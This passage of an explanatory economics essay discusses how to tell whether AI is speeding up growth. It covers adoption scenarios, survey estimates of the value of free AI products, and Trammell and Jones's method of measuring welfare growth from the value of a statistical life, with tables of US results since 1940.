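| What to watch | Slow adoption | Bottlenecks | Poor measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth once most firms use AI heavily | Rises | Stays modest | Stays modest |
| Pay and prices for work that AI can't do | Little change at first | Rise relative to the rest | No clear prediction |
| What people would accept to give up free products | Little change at first | Little change | Rises steeply |

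*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough timetable. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. If AI were doing half of that work in 2030 and growth were still 3%, slow adoption could no longer explain why growth had not risen. If AI were doing very little of that work, the other two explanations would remain largely untested.

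### What people would accept to give up free products

The same Stanford lab runs GDP-B, the survey project described earlier. Researchers might offer people $20 to give up a free app for a month, for example, and they vary the amount from person to person. The share who refuse each amount shows how much the app is worth to its users.

Suppose 100 million people use a free AI assistant and would have to be paid an average of $50 a month to give it up. The assistant then provides $60 billion of benefit a year, or about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy. It adds to growth only while that benefit is rising. If the benefit took two years to reach $60 billion, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in each year and nothing afterwards.

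The answers also depend on what else is available. Someone with two similar assistants might give up either one for $5 but demand $50 to lose both, so adding up the answers from separate surveys would miss most of the value. Surveys about social media can instead overstate the value, because a user might demand a lot to leave while their friends stay but very little if everyone left together.

The lab plans to use GDP-B to add productivity growth, the last of Nordhaus's six signs, to its tracker. Until then, the tracker can't test whether poor measurement is hiding an acceleration.

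### Welfare from the value of a life

Trammell and Jones try to measure everything that makes life better or worse, including new goods, better quality, freedom and the climate. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people give up for a small cut in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, which is the total 10,000 workers would give up if each accepted $1,370 less in pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

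People who expect a better life should pay more to keep it, but they also pay more when an extra dollar matters less to them. The VSL therefore equals lifetime utility, the satisfaction a person can expect from the rest of their life, divided by the utility of an extra dollar:

VSL = lifetime utility ÷ utility of an extra dollar

Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but the rule that links saving to interest rates shows how quickly it changes. If a safe investment pays 5% a year and people discount future satisfaction by 1% a year, they must expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4% less to them next year. This gives the main formula:

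growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

With VSL growth of 6%, lifetime utility in this example grows by 6 + 1 − 5, or 2% a year. The formula needs no price index, because inflation raises VSL growth and the interest rate by the same amount. It therefore avoids the problem of comparing prices when the goods have changed.

Trammell and Jones set the discount rate at 1% and apply the formula to the United States. Some results don't add up exactly because of rounding.

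| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Over the whole period, lifetime utility rises about sevenfold, or about fivefold if Trammell and Jones instead assume that the value of a statistical life (VSL) keeps pace with income. It only doubles under the usual method, which applies a fixed utility function with a ceiling to consumption growth of 2% a year. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods may have kept raising the ceiling.

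But all of the sevenfold gain came before 1980. The fall of 0.5% a year since then adds up to about a fifth, over the same decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Taken literally, this means the new technology did not make up for whatever else got worse.

There are good reasons not to take this decline literally. The VSL estimates up to 1980 come from census data on wages in dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the one the government uses. If the 1980 estimate was a quarter too high, that error would account for the whole decline. The result also depends on the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, plus one percentage point, because investors accept a lower return on bills for their convenience. Without the extra point, estimated lifetime utility has grown by 0.5% a year since 1980.

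Small differences like this compound over 84 years. The next table uses the version in which the VSL keeps pace with income.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 11.9 |
| Treasury bills + 1 point | 5.1 |
| Treasury bills + 2 points | 2.2 |
| Treasury bills + 3 points | 1.0 |
| Treasury bills + 4 points | 0.4 |

Americans could be twelve times as well off as in 1940 or less than half as well off, depending on a choice economists can't settle. The discount rate matters just as much, and some ways of allowing for risk also make utility growth negative. Trammell and Jones call their work preliminary and ask for better data on all three inputs.

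The measure should include free products and anything else people value, so it could have detected the hidden gains that Kurzweil describes. It shows no sign of them after 1980, though it is too imprecise to rule them out. In a growth explosion, the result would depend on whether people valued their lives much more highly. For growth of 30%, Chow and colleagues' simplest rule gives an interest rate of 31%. With that rate and a discount rate of 1%, the VSL would have to grow by more than 30% a year for lifetime utility to rise.
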